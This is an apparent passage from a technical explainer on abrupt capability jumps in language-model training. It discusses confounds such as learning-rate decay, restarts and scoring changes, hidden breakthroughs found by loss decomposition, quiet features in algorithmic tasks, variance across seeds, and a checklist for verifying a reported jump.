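Training branches from one checkpoint is a good way to separate the possible causes of a jump. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two branches of 50,000 steps in which the learning rate decays, one with only natural text and one with 7% instruction data (tasks with answers). MMLU scores rose sharply at the start of decay in both, so the rise did not require instruction data. However, the natural-text branch also contained more curated text than before, which could have contributed. Isolating the effect of the learning rate would take four branches, one for each combination of old or new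 data with a constant or falling learning rate.

Restarts can cause jumps too. Training may resume without the optimiser's running averages, which scale each adjustment of the weights, or at a different place in the data. Test scores can also jump because researchers changed the prompt or switched to a more lenient program for extracting answers. Rescoring all the saved checkpoints with the same prompt and extraction program removes the jumps caused by these scoring changes.

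### Jumps that an average hides

Averaging many sharp jumps at different steps produces a gradual curve. If every curve jumps by $\Delta$ from a level of zero, their average at step $t$ is

$$\bar y(t) = \Delta\,F(t),$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of curves that have jumped by then. Suppose ten runs go from 0% to 100% at steps 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 100,000. Their average climbs by ten points every 10,000 steps, although no run ever scores anything between 0% and 100%. The same formula applies to the questions in a test and to the skills that contribute to the total loss.

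If a model learns 100 skills at different steps, and each lowers the loss by 1 nat on 1% of the tokens, then each skill lowers the overall loss by only 0.01 nats. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, this is a jump of $0.5\sigma$, slightly below the detection limit even with 77 flat checkpoints on either side. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly while the loss on the whole body of text declined smoothly.

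In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) look for such events without choosing a skill in advance. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in loss by example and by direction in weight space.

1. At successive checkpoints, it finds the directions in which the loss curves most strongly. It discards those along which the average loss doesn't fall over the run.
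2. For each example $x$ and direction $b$, it estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement in that direction. With weights $\theta_t$ at checkpoint $t$, the main term is
$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\;\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$
which is the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved. A slope of −2 and a movement of 0.1 would lower the loss on that example by 0.2. A smaller term corrects for curvature.
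3. It adds up these changes over time and groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

POLCA was tested on a network with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The average loss levelled off around step 1,000, so a group was counted as having a hidden breakthrough if its steepest acceleration came, on average, after that step. The table compares ways of splitting the loss.

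| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carry tokens in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 97% | 35.5% |

POLCA separated both the digit positions and the tokens that required carrying, while curves of the whole loss separated only the digit positions. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, Kangaslahti and colleagues found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

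The 35.5% figure needs some caution because the acceleration rule returns a step for every curve, including pure noise, and a random position in a long run will usually fall after step 1,000. Even a real breakthrough along one direction may not be a jump in what the model can do, since the total loss on the same tokens often stayed smooth. The method also requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and so far the evidence comes from small models.

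### Progress before the loss falls

A continuous metric can stay flat while a model learns parts of a skill. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of compute budgets and then fell rapidly. Similar transitions occurred within individual runs.

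Naidu and colleagues then trained linear probes to read intermediate results of standard algorithms, such as the carry bits in addition, from the models' internal values. As a baseline, they applied the same probes to networks with random weights. The probes could read several of these results before the loss fell, and the paper calls these results "quiet features". Many quiet features faded after the transition, perhaps because the models switched to other representations.

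In binary addition, partial progress may not affect the loss. Each bit of the sum depends on two input bits and a carry, and changing any one of the three flips the result. If the input bits are random, a model that uses the carry and only one input bit can predict the result no better than chance. Its loss stays at $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, until the model combines all three, and can then drop abruptly to zero even if the model learned the three parts gradually.

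The researchers removed these features from the models' internal values to test whether the models used them. For 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than $10^{-9}$ to 0.031, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing the queue, the list of points still to visit in a graph search, raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.128. Removing one of the input bits had an effect in longer sums but not in 16-bit addition.

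The addition models' loss was near zero before the removal, so they had already solved the task. Removing the carry therefore shows that the finished model relies on it, but not that learning it caused the drop in loss earlier in training.

Intervening before or during the transition provides stronger evidence. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that an induction circuit could form within one layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models went through the transition earlier. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. This recovered most of the performance difference, so the new patterns were an important part of what changed.

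A capability can jump even when internal measurements change gradually. Barez and colleagues point out that many attention heads can develop gradually and together produce a sharp transition.

### What repeated runs show

The sparse-attention study used ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a sequence-repetition task, the first correct prediction came at steps scattered throughout training, and earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did.

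Those dates come from a single example, and the study found that models began solving different examples of the same task at different times. When the analysis was repeated with several examples at the largest model size, seven of the ten models solved all of them. An average over many examples would be less abrupt than the curve for any one of them.

*PolyPythias* appears to find the opposite. Accuracy on common benchmarks developed similarly across the same ten seeds per size, and the largest improvement generally came after step 1,000. Only two runs, both with 410 million parameters, had final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had spikes in their training loss.

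The two findings are compatible. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and each run learns each question at a random step, independently of the others. Halfway through the rise, about half the runs will fail any given question, but their overall scores will differ by only about two percentage points. *PolyPythias* provides some support for this. It used Cohen's κ to measure agreement between two runs' answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then fell to about 0.5, so runs with similar scores still disagreed on many questions.

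The benchmark evaluations were also too sparse to reveal small differences in timing. They took place at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000, and then roughly every 10,000 steps.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast between individual runs and averages when they varied model size instead of training time. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models got larger, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score mostly rose gradually, along with the share of successful runs. The models still fell into two groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

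The spread between runs can show whether a smooth average hides jumps. If every run jumps from 0% to 100%, the standard deviation between runs is 50 points when the average is 50%. If all runs rise gradually together, the standard deviation is close to the measurement noise. Aligning the runs at their largest changes is less reliable, because this makes even pure noise appear to contain a jump.

### Checks for a reported jump

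The cheapest checks use records and checkpoints that already exist, while new training runs cost the most.

1. **Training log.** Compare the changepoint with the dates of changes in learning rate, data, batch size and test setup, and with any restarts. If one of them coincides with the jump, train a short branch without that change.
2. **Item-level scores.** Suppose the score on a 1,000-question test rises by 20 points. If 200 questions go from wrong to right at one checkpoint and stay right, they probably share a cause. If they switch over 20 checkpoints, the change was gradual. It also helps to read the answers, since the model may only have learned the required format.
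3. **Continuous metric.** Score the same answers by the probability of each correct token, and run the changepoint search again with a penalty suited to the new noise. If the jump disappears, the original scoring probably created it. If it remains, the model may still have learned parts of the skill earlier.
4. **Independent internal measurement.** Choose a measurement that doesn't use the test scores, such as how strongly a head attends to the relevant token, and date it by the same rule. Copying the new component into an earlier checkpoint, or blocking its formation in a new run, tests whether it matters.
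5. **Several seeds.** Report the date of the jump in each run, including the runs where it never happened, instead of dating the average curve. Even if all ten runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 69%.
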